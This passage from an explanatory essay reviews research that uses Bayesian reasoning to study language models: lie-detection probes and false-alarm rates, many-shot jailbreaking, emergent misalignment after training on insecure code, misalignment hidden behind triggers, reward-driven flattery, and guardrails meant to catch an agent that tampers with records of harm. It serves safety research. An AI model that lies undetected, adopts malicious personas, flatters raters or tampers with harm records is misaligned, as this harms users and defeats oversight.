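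Probes can also learn the wording of lies. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. On Llama-3.3-70B, 78 lies and 112 honest replies were the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Directions found by comparing honest and deceptive role-play mostly responded to the words of a denial. A direction found by comparing answerable with unanswerable questions, each followed by the same scripted denial, separated lies from honest replies on two of four models and narrowly on a third. They also compared six detectors across several kinds of lie. With the cutoff set to wrongly flag 1% of honest answers, the highest share of lies that any detector caught on any model was 47%.

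It is also unclear whether one probe can detect every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), many of the probes easily detected several kinds, but a probe trained for a particular kind was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. Lies may therefore share some internal signal without all being equally easy to detect.

### When lies are rare

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, and one answer in a thousand is a lie. A million answers then contain 1,000 lies, of which the detector catches 950. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest answers. The probability that a flagged answer is a lie is

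950 / (950 + 9,990) = 0.087

so only about 9% of the alarms are right. On a test set in which half the answers are lies, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Balanced accuracy and AUROC don't show this difference, because neither depends on how common lies are.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the remaining lies. If the detector caught every lie, 9.1% of its alarms would be right. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.5% of honest answers, 16% of its alarms would be right. The false-alarm rate is also easy to underestimate, because testers often set the cutoff using answers to ordinary instructions, and honest answers about sensitive subjects may trigger the detector more often. If it actually flagged 3% of honest answers, only 3% of its alarms would be right.

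Such a detector can still help a reviewer decide what to examine. A reviewer who checked only the flagged answers would read about 1% of all answers and see 95% of the lies. But a flag alone would be a poor reason to accuse a model of lying.

A second detector can help if its mistakes are different. Suppose it also catches 95% of the lies that the first one caught, and the reviewer acts only when both raise an alarm. About 902 lies remain. The number of false alarms depends on how often the second detector repeats the first one's mistakes:

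| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 100 | 90% |
| 10% | 999 | 47% |
| 50% | 4,995 | 15% |
| 95% | 9,490 | 9% |

In the last row, the second detector flags lies and the first detector's false alarms equally often, so it adds no information. A second probe trained on the same examples as the first might add little. If both respond to the words "I do not know", they will flag the same honest denials. Evidence from another source, such as the French translation that reveals which gender the model assumes the user to be, is less likely to produce the same false alarms.

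A contradiction can also be the second signal. If a contradiction at most doubles the odds of a lie, it raises the probability from 9% to no more than 16%. If a reviewer counts only large contradictions, and these occur in 50% of deceptive cases but only 5% of honest ones, the probability rises to 49%. This assumes those rates hold among answers the probe has already flagged. An unfamiliar subject could both confuse the probe and make an honest model's answers unstable, and then the contradiction would be much weaker evidence.

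## Can Bayes' rule predict how a model generalizes from prompts and training?

A developer who puts examples in a prompt, or trains a model on new data, wants to predict what else will change. Using Bayes' rule, the developer can treat the examples as evidence about a hidden cause, such as the assistant's character, calculate how far they shift the probabilities, and work out how such a character would behave in other situations. This approach has produced accurate numerical predictions for prompts in a few settings. It also explains some surprising results of training, but gives little idea of how large the effects will be.

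### Examples in a prompt

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how many examples it takes for an assistant to adopt a character that post-training normally suppresses. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether certain statements were things it would say. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, each with the answer that a character such as a psychopath or a narcissist would give. They read the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on a new question. The character would agree with only half of the statements, so the model couldn't match it by always saying yes.

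They combined the examples with activation steering, which changes a network's activations while it runs. To build a steering vector, they averaged the activations on text that fits the character and subtracted the average on text that doesn't. They then added some multiple m of the result to the activations. Their equation for the combined effect is

log(P(character) / P(not character)) = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

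where N is the number of examples and b is the log of the prior odds. The numbers a and γ set the strength of the steering and of the examples, and α makes later examples count for less. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change to the prior, because it adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

To see how this produces sudden switches, suppose that b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, and that steering adds 2 to the log-odds:

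| Examples | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the character, no steering | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Probability of the character, with steering | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

The steering hardly changes the model's behaviour when there are no examples, but with 16 examples it raises the probability from 12% to 50%. A tester who tried the steering and the 16 examples only separately could easily conclude that both were fairly safe. The switch comes where the log-odds are zero, at 36 examples without steering and 16 with it.

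Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α separately for each of five characters, then predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities, and the predicted switch points had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones. The team also tested Qwen and Gemma models of about the same size, and a task without characters in which the model had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news.

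These are good predictions, though a curve with four adjustable parameters can fit many smooth transitions. Predicting a switch also requires earlier measurements of the same character in the same model. The best support for the Bayesian reading is that the effects of examples and steering add in log-odds, since they could have combined in a more complicated way. Calling one of them a prior is more arbitrary, because a fixed piece of extra evidence would have the same effect.

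Bigelow and colleagues added the discount α to Bayes' rule because earlier experiments had found that evidence accumulates more slowly than it would for a Bayesian who treats the examples as independent. Such a Bayesian would count each example equally, so α would be zero. With α at 0.5, a hundred examples count for only ten times as much as one. The equation no longer holds when the steering is too strong, and steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini.

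This work is useful for studying many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests until the real assistant does the same. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues had already applied a Bayesian account to such prompts in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024).

### Training episodes as evidence

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in February 2026, extends this reasoning from prompts to weights. Pretraining supplies the prior over characters, and each training episode, an input with the response the developers want, supplies the evidence:

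P(character | response, input) ∝ P(response | character, input) × P(character)

The result is still a distribution, so a prompt can shift it further after training.

Suppose the odds that the author is malicious are 1 to 99 before training. The model then trains on a reply that contains a security hole nobody asked for, and a malicious author is 50 times as likely as a well-meaning one to write it. The posterior odds are 50 to 99, a probability of 34%. Now suppose the user had asked for the same insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about it. Both authors would then be equally likely to write it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1%.

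This matches the 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues accidentally discovered emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned an assistant on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, argues that this control defines the phenomenon, because the text is nearly identical and only the implied intention differs.

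Inoculation prompting turns the control into a safety technique. Developers who have to train on some bad behaviour rewrite the training prompts to ask for it, then leave out the request when people use the model. On the persona account, this works because obeying an odd request is weak evidence about someone's character. But it may not remove emergent misalignment completely. Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that common remedies can hide the misalignment behind a trigger, so that it reappears when a prompt resembles the training data. A Bayesian could explain this too, since the inoculated examples are compatible with a character who behaves badly only in response to such prompts.

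The account also covers less worrying cases. After Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic bird names, it sometimes answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by saying the United States had 38 states. This fits the account because old bird names are good evidence of when an author lived.

However, this arithmetic predicts more misalignment than was observed. If a second piece of insecure code had the same likelihood ratio, it would raise the probability of malice from 34% to 96%, and a third would raise it above 99.9%. After 6,000 examples, the model should be certain. But Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in only 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

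Several explanations could reconcile the numbers. The examples may share a source, so each new one adds little evidence. They may be as much evidence for a sarcastic or careless character as for a malicious one, and even a malicious character would answer many questions normally. But the persona selection model doesn't specify the priors or the likelihoods, so it would also have been compatible with a rate of 2% or 80%.

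The damage is also easier to undo than it would be if the model simply accumulated evidence. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) restored a misaligned model's good behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. If every example counted equally, a few hundred could not outweigh the several thousand that caused the misalignment. Each harmless example may be much stronger evidence about character, but it seems at least as likely that recent training has more influence than earlier training.

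### Reward as evidence

For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the Bayesian description is a theorem, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of it. Let p be the old model, q any candidate for the new one, and r(x) the reward for a text x. Training tries to maximize

J(q) = Σ q(x) × r(x) − β × KL(q, p)

The formula given at the start for the best possible model was p*(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log Z + β log(p*(x) / p(x)). Putting this into the objective, the old model cancels out and leaves

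J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q, p*)

The first term is the same for every candidate. The second is zero when q equals p* and negative otherwise, so p* is the optimum.

This is a Bayesian update in which the evidence is that a hypothetical judge accepted the text. The judge accepts a text x with probability exp((r(x) − highest reward) / β), so it always accepts the text with the highest reward. This acceptance probability is the likelihood, and p* is the distribution of texts given that the judge accepted them. One could produce p* without training by sampling from the old model and discarding the texts the judge rejects. Korbak and colleagues point out this connection with filtering and give a simpler example, a rule against swearing, where the posterior is the old model's distribution restricted to texts without swear words.

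The judge's approval may be unrelated to truth. Suppose a user shows a model a bad business plan. The old model criticizes the plan 90% of the time and praises it 10% of the time, and raters give 1 point for praise and none for criticism. If β is 0.25, the judge accepts all of the praise but only 1.8% of the criticism, so the new model praises the plan 86% of the time. This is the correct posterior given that the rater was pleased, even though the plan is still bad.

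The developer also partly chooses how strong the evidence is by setting β, which determines how much one point of reward counts. With β at 1, the same ratings would raise the rate of praise only to 23%. In ordinary inference, the data determine how strong the evidence is, and more data make it stronger. Here, training for longer brings the model closer to the same optimum without adding evidence.

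The theorem also doesn't predict how training generalizes. The objective scores the model only on the training prompts, so an optimal model could answer other prompts in any way. For example, we can't predict from a reward for insecure code how the model will answer questions about dictators unless we also assume that a single hidden character influences both kinds of answer. That assumption comes from the persona selection model and needs separate evidence.

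Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account does not yet explain some regularities. For example, Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The reward usually comes from a second model trained to predict human preferences, and the language model can learn to exploit that second model's mistakes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* mentions a finding that explicit KL penalties help a model earn more of this predicted reward without improving its answers by the true standard.

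In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, itself behaves like Bayesian sampling. They trained small image and text classifiers many times from random starting weights and counted how often training ended with each pattern of answers on new data. They compared these counts with estimates of the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that randomly chosen weights would give that pattern if they fitted the training data. The two agreed closely, which suggests that much of a network's preference for simple solutions comes from its architecture rather than the training procedure. Post-training is very different from training these classifiers, because it starts from one particular set of pretrained weights and often changes them only slightly. Even if gradient descent sampled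 perfectly from the posterior, its prior would be over weights, and this might not correspond to a sensible prior over characters.

### Inference or accumulation?

Emergent misalignment might occur without any inference about character. A training step that makes insecure code more likely changes many weights, and some of those weights may also affect answers about dictators. Nadaf calls this the accumulation account, and in July 2026 published an experiment to compare it with the inference account.

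Nadaf worked with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained model. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as cautious. Since the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. Nadaf did this for four subjects and kept the directions in which the activations differed most. The main results were mixed:

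| Question | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Do different subjects share these directions before harmful training? | Yes, their overlap was 657 times what chance would give | They come from a post-trained model, so pretraining may not be their source |
| Does the framing of the code matter at the first training step? | Yes, insecure code pushed harder towards misaligned answers than the same code framed as teaching material, in 69% of question groups | The difference was only about 7% of the push they had in common |
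| Does the framing still matter after 375 steps? | No, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned after insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after the teaching version | Both rates were low |
| Does blocking the directions during harmful training prevent misalignment? | Yes, the rate fell from 27.7% to zero, compared with 27.5% when Nadaf blocked random directions | The model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour |
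| Does spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects make it more harmful? | Slightly, on the main measure | The effect was about a quarter of the size Nadaf had required, and a second measure gave the opposite sign |

The third row fits the inference account least well. That account is best at explaining the difference between insecure code and the same code with an innocent purpose, but the difference did not appear in the model's behaviour here. The result doesn't support the account, though the model may have been too small or too weakly misaligned to show the difference.

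Nadaf's results show that the directions matter. Adding them to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, and blocking them kept the model from becoming broadly misaligned. But the blocking experiment doesn't favor either account. Nadaf had set a condition that the model should still learn the narrow task, and with the directions blocked it didn't learn to give bad medical advice at all. Both accounts would predict no broader misalignment in that case.

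The last row tests a more distinctive prediction, that a Bayesian should learn more about character from varied data. Bad medical advice could come from someone who knows no medicine, but bad advice in medicine, finance, sport and programming is harder to explain without malice or general recklessness. Nadaf found that mixed training raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than adding together the weight changes from four separate training runs did, which was below the threshold of 44 nats set beforehand. Misaligned answers were more common after mixed training than after training on one subject (27% compared with 15%), but chance could explain the difference.

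In its strongest form, the inference account predicts that the pretraining loss is flat along the persona direction, leaving the model free to move along it. Nadaf also tested this prediction and found that the loss wasn't flat. Nadaf found that inoculation prompting weakened the first training step's push towards misalignment, but didn't check whether the fully trained model behaved better. All of these results come from a single model, so they can't settle the question in general.

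### Looking for the characters before post-training

The persona selection model assumes that the characters already exist when post-training begins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this. It tracks the directions for four character traits, including evil, through 17 stages of OLMo-3 7B's pretraining, and reports that they emerge early and stay stable.

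If a post-trained model's characters come from pretraining, a base model should be able to recognize them from their writing. Amram (2026) tested this in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*. Amram secretly told Olmo-3-7B-Instruct that it wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, so it should act helpfully. The model then answered everyday moral dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives back too much change. Amram removed every answer that looked harmful or unusual.

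The corresponding base model then computed the log probability of each remaining answer twice, once after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and once after a neutral description. The first value minus the second is the weight of evidence that the assistant is secretly harmful.

Amram added up this evidence over 30 answers at a time. The totals separated the secretly harmful assistant from an ordinary one with an AUROC of 0.94. Asking a post-trained model which instructions had produced the answers worked much worse. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48, about the same as guessing, and the model that had written the answers scored 0.36.

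Each piece of evidence was weak. One ordinary-looking answer about a lazy classmate scored +0.7, which only doubles the odds of a secret wish to harm relative to a secret wish for friendship. It took many such answers to tell the two wishes apart reliably, just as it takes many flips to distinguish two coins with similar biases.

This is impressive evidence that base models represent characters in more detail than an assistant reveals when asked. It doesn't show that training selects among those characters, because the hidden wish came from a prompt. The AUROC also measures only ranking, so a posterior computed from the summed evidence might be far too confident or not confident enough. When the same assistants wrote sequences of numbers instead of advice, the base model couldn't distinguish the harmful wish from the friendly one.

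### An explanation without characters

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, propose that harmful training most affects prompts similar to the training data. Using the model's activations from before the harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 questions from real conversations was from the training data. They then scored how evil the model's answers were after the training. In 12 combinations of model and training data, answers to questions further from the training data tended to be less evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before the harmful training, the correlation was close to zero.

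They argue that a general switch to an evil character would not depend on distance in this way. When they told four models to be evil in the system prompt, the average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the same models after training on insecure code. Showing the models eight examples of evil answers gave a correlation of +0.43. Changing only the format of the training data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

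Similarity is a useful predictor of the effect, but the correlations overstate how well it works for a single question, because Li and colleagues calculated them on averages of up to 20 questions and used the network layer that gave the best result. The finding is also a weaker objection to the persona account than it seems. A Bayesian can consider characters between wholly good and wholly evil, such as one who gives reckless advice but is otherwise decent. Bad advice supports that hypothesis at least as strongly as it supports a wholly evil one, and averaging over all the hypotheses would produce more harm on questions that resemble the training data. The comparison with evil prompts is also less clear for individual models, since the correlation ranged from −0.66 for Olmo to +0.69 for Gemma.

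This defence is hard to test because almost any pattern of generalization would fit some set of characters. The similarity account is easier to test, since anyone can calculate the distances before training.

Another approach predicts the spread of bad behaviour without explaining it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five post-trained models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. They converted each rate to a position z on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a straight line:

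z(other subject) = c + s × z(training subject)

For instance, if c were −1 and s were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would also give them to 16% of questions about home repairs. If the rate on medical questions were 84%, the rate on home repairs would be 34%.

Changing the model, learning rate or amount of training mostly moved the results along the same line. Mukherjee and colleagues could therefore fit the line to four models and predict the results for the fifth. The predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe answers. This is the best numerical forecast of generalization from training among these studies, but it requires first training other models on the same subject.

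We would expect a shared line if a single hidden character influenced the answers in both subjects. But the slope for unsafe answers depended on which layers the researchers trained. When they trained on medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 if they changed only the first three layers and 0.37 if they changed only the last three. The examples were the same in both cases and provided the same evidence about the author, so an account based only on evidence cannot explain the difference in slope.

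### One malicious character?

Models trained on harmful data can describe themselves as aligned while still giving harmful answers, contrary to what might be expected if such training selects a malicious character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six kinds of harmful data and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned description, yet they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65%, 97% and 92% of test questions, respectively.

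A model's admission that it is malicious and its denial would both count as confirming the persona account if a defender explained the denial by saying that a malicious character would lie about itself. To make the test informative, the defender would have to say in advance why bad legal advice suggests a liar and bad financial advice suggests someone candid.

Training may also damage the characters themselves. Bayes' rule changes the probability of each hypothesis but not its predictions, so if harmful training only made the assistant's default character more malicious, the model should still be able to play other characters as before. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had four large models play 100 characters and answer a morality questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o's characters gave much cruder answers after it was fine-tuned on insecure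 code, choosing one of the two extremes 73% of the time, up from 19% before.

Their repeated answers to the same question also became less consistent, with an index of consistency falling by 75% on average across the four models after training on insecure code. Much of this drop came from fine-tuning in general, because training on secure code reduced the index by 60%. The models showed no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Costa and Vicente think a shift towards malicious characters and a decline in the model's ability to play characters may happen together. In Bayesian terms, training would then change the likelihoods as well as the prior.

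Evidence from inside the networks favours the persona account more. Wang and colleagues identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o's activations that strongly controls emergent misalignment and can predict whether a model will show it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Weakening such features returned some misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. The truth probes of Sturgeon and colleagues also moved more after emergent misalignment than after role-play.

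Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found stories about villains and domination, which fits the persona account. But fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned. Fine-tuning did change the model's behaviour when the researchers first had a language model turn the same content into questions and answers.

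This result may still fit the persona account. A villainous answer in an assistant's voice is evidence about the assistant, whereas a story about a villain is only evidence that villains exist, which the model had already learned. But Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the difference came from the question-and-answer format or from a language model having written the text. If the second explanation is right, the effect depends on something other than what the text implies about its author's character.

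### What did anyone predict in advance?

Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting were already known when Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model, so the model explained them but did not predict them. Bigelow and colleagues did predict results they had left out of their fit, but those results came from the same experiment as the data they fitted. Amram's test is closer to a prediction because it followed from the theory, which had been formulated without relying on the result. Nadaf went furthest by choosing the directions before any harmful training and setting several thresholds in advance. Some of the results did not meet those thresholds.

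Alongside the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues recommended training on stories about admirable AI systems, reasoning that an assistant draws on the AI characters in its training data. Three months later, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reported relevant experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test improved its score on that test but did not reduce misalignment in separate audits. Training on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, and on documents about the constitution that describes Claude's intended character, improved its behaviour more widely, even though this material was nothing like the test.

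This is one of the better results for the persona account. Many characters would behave well in a test-like dilemma, so good behaviour there is weak evidence of good character, whereas a document about Claude's values describes the character directly. An account based on similarity would, if anything, have predicted the opposite, since the dilemmas were much closer to the test than the stories were. The prediction wasn't completely blind, however, because Marks and colleagues could already cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining data made the resulting assistant behave better.

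Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A Bayesian can explain a narrow change as easily as a broad one, by supposing that the training examples fitted a character who behaves well only in situations like the ones they show. Predicting which will happen would require estimating the likelihoods before training, perhaps by having a base model score the planned examples under different descriptions of the assistant, as Amram did with finished answers. None of the studies described here has made such a forecast and compared it with the trained model's behaviour.

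## Can models be made more Bayesian, and would that make them safer?

Developers can train individual Bayesian properties into a model. Calibration rewards teach it to state accurate confidence, and the training in *From Drift to Coherence* makes its early forecasts agree with its later ones. Neither method teaches the model to work out what new evidence implies. Qiu and colleagues try to teach this skill in a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper by having language models imitate an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

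### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

The task, as van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) describe it in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, is to recommend flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which one the user wanted. Each user has a fixed weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for every feature, and chooses the flight with the highest

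score = Σ weight × value of the feature

where the values run from 0 to 1. Suppose one flight has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.6, and another has a price of 0.8 and a duration of 0.2. A user with weights of −1 for price and −0.5 for duration gives them −0.5 and −0.9, and takes the first. With the two weights swapped, the scores are −0.7 and −0.6, and the user takes the second. Each choice is therefore evidence about the weights.

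There are only 624 possible users with at least one preference, so a program can keep a probability for each and apply Bayes' rule after every choice. This ideal assistant is right 81% of the time in the final round, and it can't do better because four earlier choices don't fully reveal the user's preferences. Ordinary language models did much worse and often stopped improving after the first round. People improved more than most of the models but also did worse than the ideal assistant.

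Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned models in two ways. In oracle teaching, the model copies an assistant that knows the user's weights and always recommends the right flight. In Bayesian teaching, it copies the ideal Bayesian assistant, which often guesses wrong in the early rounds. Bayesian teaching consistently worked better, and the resulting models agreed with the ideal assistant about 80% of the time. Their training on flights also carried over to recommending hotels and products in an online shop.

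Training on the Bayesian's answers, some of which are wrong, probably works better than training on the oracle's correct answers because the Bayesian's are less noisy. With unlimited data, training on the oracle's answers should also produce the posterior predictive, by the earlier log-loss argument. Suppose the evidence so far gives the three flights probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The oracle recommends the first flight only half the time, and the model can't tell from the conversation when it will. The Bayesian recommends it every time, so each example demonstrates the same correct inference.

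The method trains a model to copy an ideal Bayesian, which can be built only for tasks where someone can write down the hypotheses and likelihoods. The success in online shopping is encouraging because an ideal Bayesian would be hard to build for that task. But shopping, like the training task, involves inferring someone's tastes from their choices, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained this way would update better on other kinds of evidence, such as evidence that a file is malicious.

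### Does the trained model hold Bayesian beliefs?

Tsvilodub and colleagues examined these models, mainly the versions of Gemma-2-9B, to see whether they only act like Bayesians. They set four requirements, each stricter than the one before:

| Requirement | Measure | Bayesian teaching | Oracle teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act like a Bayesian | Agreement with the ideal assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
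| Represent the right beliefs | KL divergence of the probe's reading from the correct posterior | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Use those beliefs | Balanced accuracy after a change to the belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Turn them into a choice correctly | Agreement when a program chooses, using the probed beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The untrained model agreed with the ideal assistant about a third of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. The Bayes-taught model also made more sensible mistakes than the oracle-taught model. When it was wrong, it gave the ideal assistant's second and last choices average probabilities of 52% and 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle-taught model.

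The probes could read the beliefs from about the fifteenth of the network's 42 layers onwards. More accurate readings in a conversation did not predict better recommendations, so Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the beliefs to see whether the recommendations would change too. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the evidence pointed strongly to one preference, such as a liking for low prices, and mixed this average equally with the model's own activations. They scored the results by balanced accuracy, which here gives equal weight to cases where the new belief should change the recommendation and cases where it shouldn't.

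The Bayes-taught model usually responded correctly, while the oracle-taught model was close to chance. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. But the change had to cover eight layers and 33 tokens to work, which suggests the belief is spread widely through the network. The researchers chose those layers and tokens to suit the Bayes-taught model, so the test may understate how much the oracle-taught model uses its beliefs.

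For the last requirement, a program calculated the best flight from the beliefs that the probes had found. This hardly improved on the Bayes-taught model's own choices, but raised the oracle-taught model's agreement from 0.69 to 0.78. The oracle-taught model therefore encoded more information about the user than it used in its choices. Inserting the Bayes-taught model's beliefs into it raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.52 to 0.61, so better beliefs alone would not have closed the gap.

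This difference matters when monitoring a model with probes, because a correct reading of the oracle-taught model's belief would often fail to predict its recommendation. Bayesian teaching made the model's recommendations more consistent with its beliefs, at least on this highly structured task. Llama and Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

### A cautious bound on harm

A Bayesian system could also supervise an agent that isn't Bayesian. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. It blocks the action if the risk is too high.

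Averaging over the theories, as the posterior predictive does, can hide a serious risk. Suppose an action causes an accident if the next flip of a coin from the drawer is tails. After heads, heads, tails, the average risk is 0.365, but the real risk is 0.2 with coin A and 0.7 with coin B. Bengio and colleagues instead look for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, the one with the highest

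P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action)

The products are 0.67 × 0.2 = 0.13 for coin A and 0.33 × 0.7 = 0.23 for coin B, so the guardrail uses coin B's estimate of 0.7.

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, this estimate will eventually be at least as high as the true risk. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. The theory the guardrail picks has at least as large a product of posterior and probability of harm as the true theory, but no larger posterior, so its probability of harm cannot be lower. But the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough. After only two heads, the guardrail would pick coin A and report a risk of 0.2, although there is still a 12% chance that the coin is B.

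A second theorem covers observations that depend on one another, as an agent's do when its actions affect what it sees next. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk estimate among the theories it kept. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never drops the true theory. For the two coins and a δ of 0.1, α must be below 0.05. With α at 0.049, the guardrail keeps coin B after three heads in a row and drops it after four.

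This guarantee requires a lot of caution when there are many theories. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and δ is 0.01, α must be below one in a hundred million, so a very far-fetched theory can block an action. Both theorems also assume that the true theory is among those considered. If it is missing, the posterior may settle on a theory that underestimates the harm, just as the Bayesian in the earlier example became sure that a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time.

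Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game with ten slot-machine arms and 1,024 possible theories about what they pay. The machine explodes if a single payout is too large, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every move, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average risk. No guarantee covered those values, because any guarantee in this game requires α below 1/1,024.

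The game also shows the limits of judging one action at a time. Even a guardrail that used the true risk of each action, and allowed any risk up to 10%, could let an agent take 25 actions in a row with a 10% risk each. The chance of an explosion would then be 93%.

Keeping several theories helps if an agent might tamper with the records of harm. "Harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" make identical predictions until somebody interferes with the recording, so earlier data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories. If the "harm occurred" theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

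### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to a whole AI system. They call it Scientist AI because it would explain the world without trying to change it. Its world model would generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and a second part would answer questions by averaging over those theories. People could use the system for research or as a guardrail for agents. In the short term, they propose fine-tuning an existing language model to explain what could go wrong with a request. In the long term, they propose training from scratch, because a model that learned by imitating people may have picked up human drives.

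In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop Scientist AI (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). Its main publication since then, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is a formal safety argument that depends on two design choices.

One choice is to label most training text as something a person or organization said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system would record that the company made the statement, and treat whether the product is safe as a separate, hidden fact to infer. The other choice, consequence invariance, is that training must never favour a predictor because of the effects of its predictions. For instance, developers may not choose between two saved versions by comparing their errors in use, because this could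 favour a version that makes the world more predictable.

The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous if its answers, even after a guardrail filters them, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

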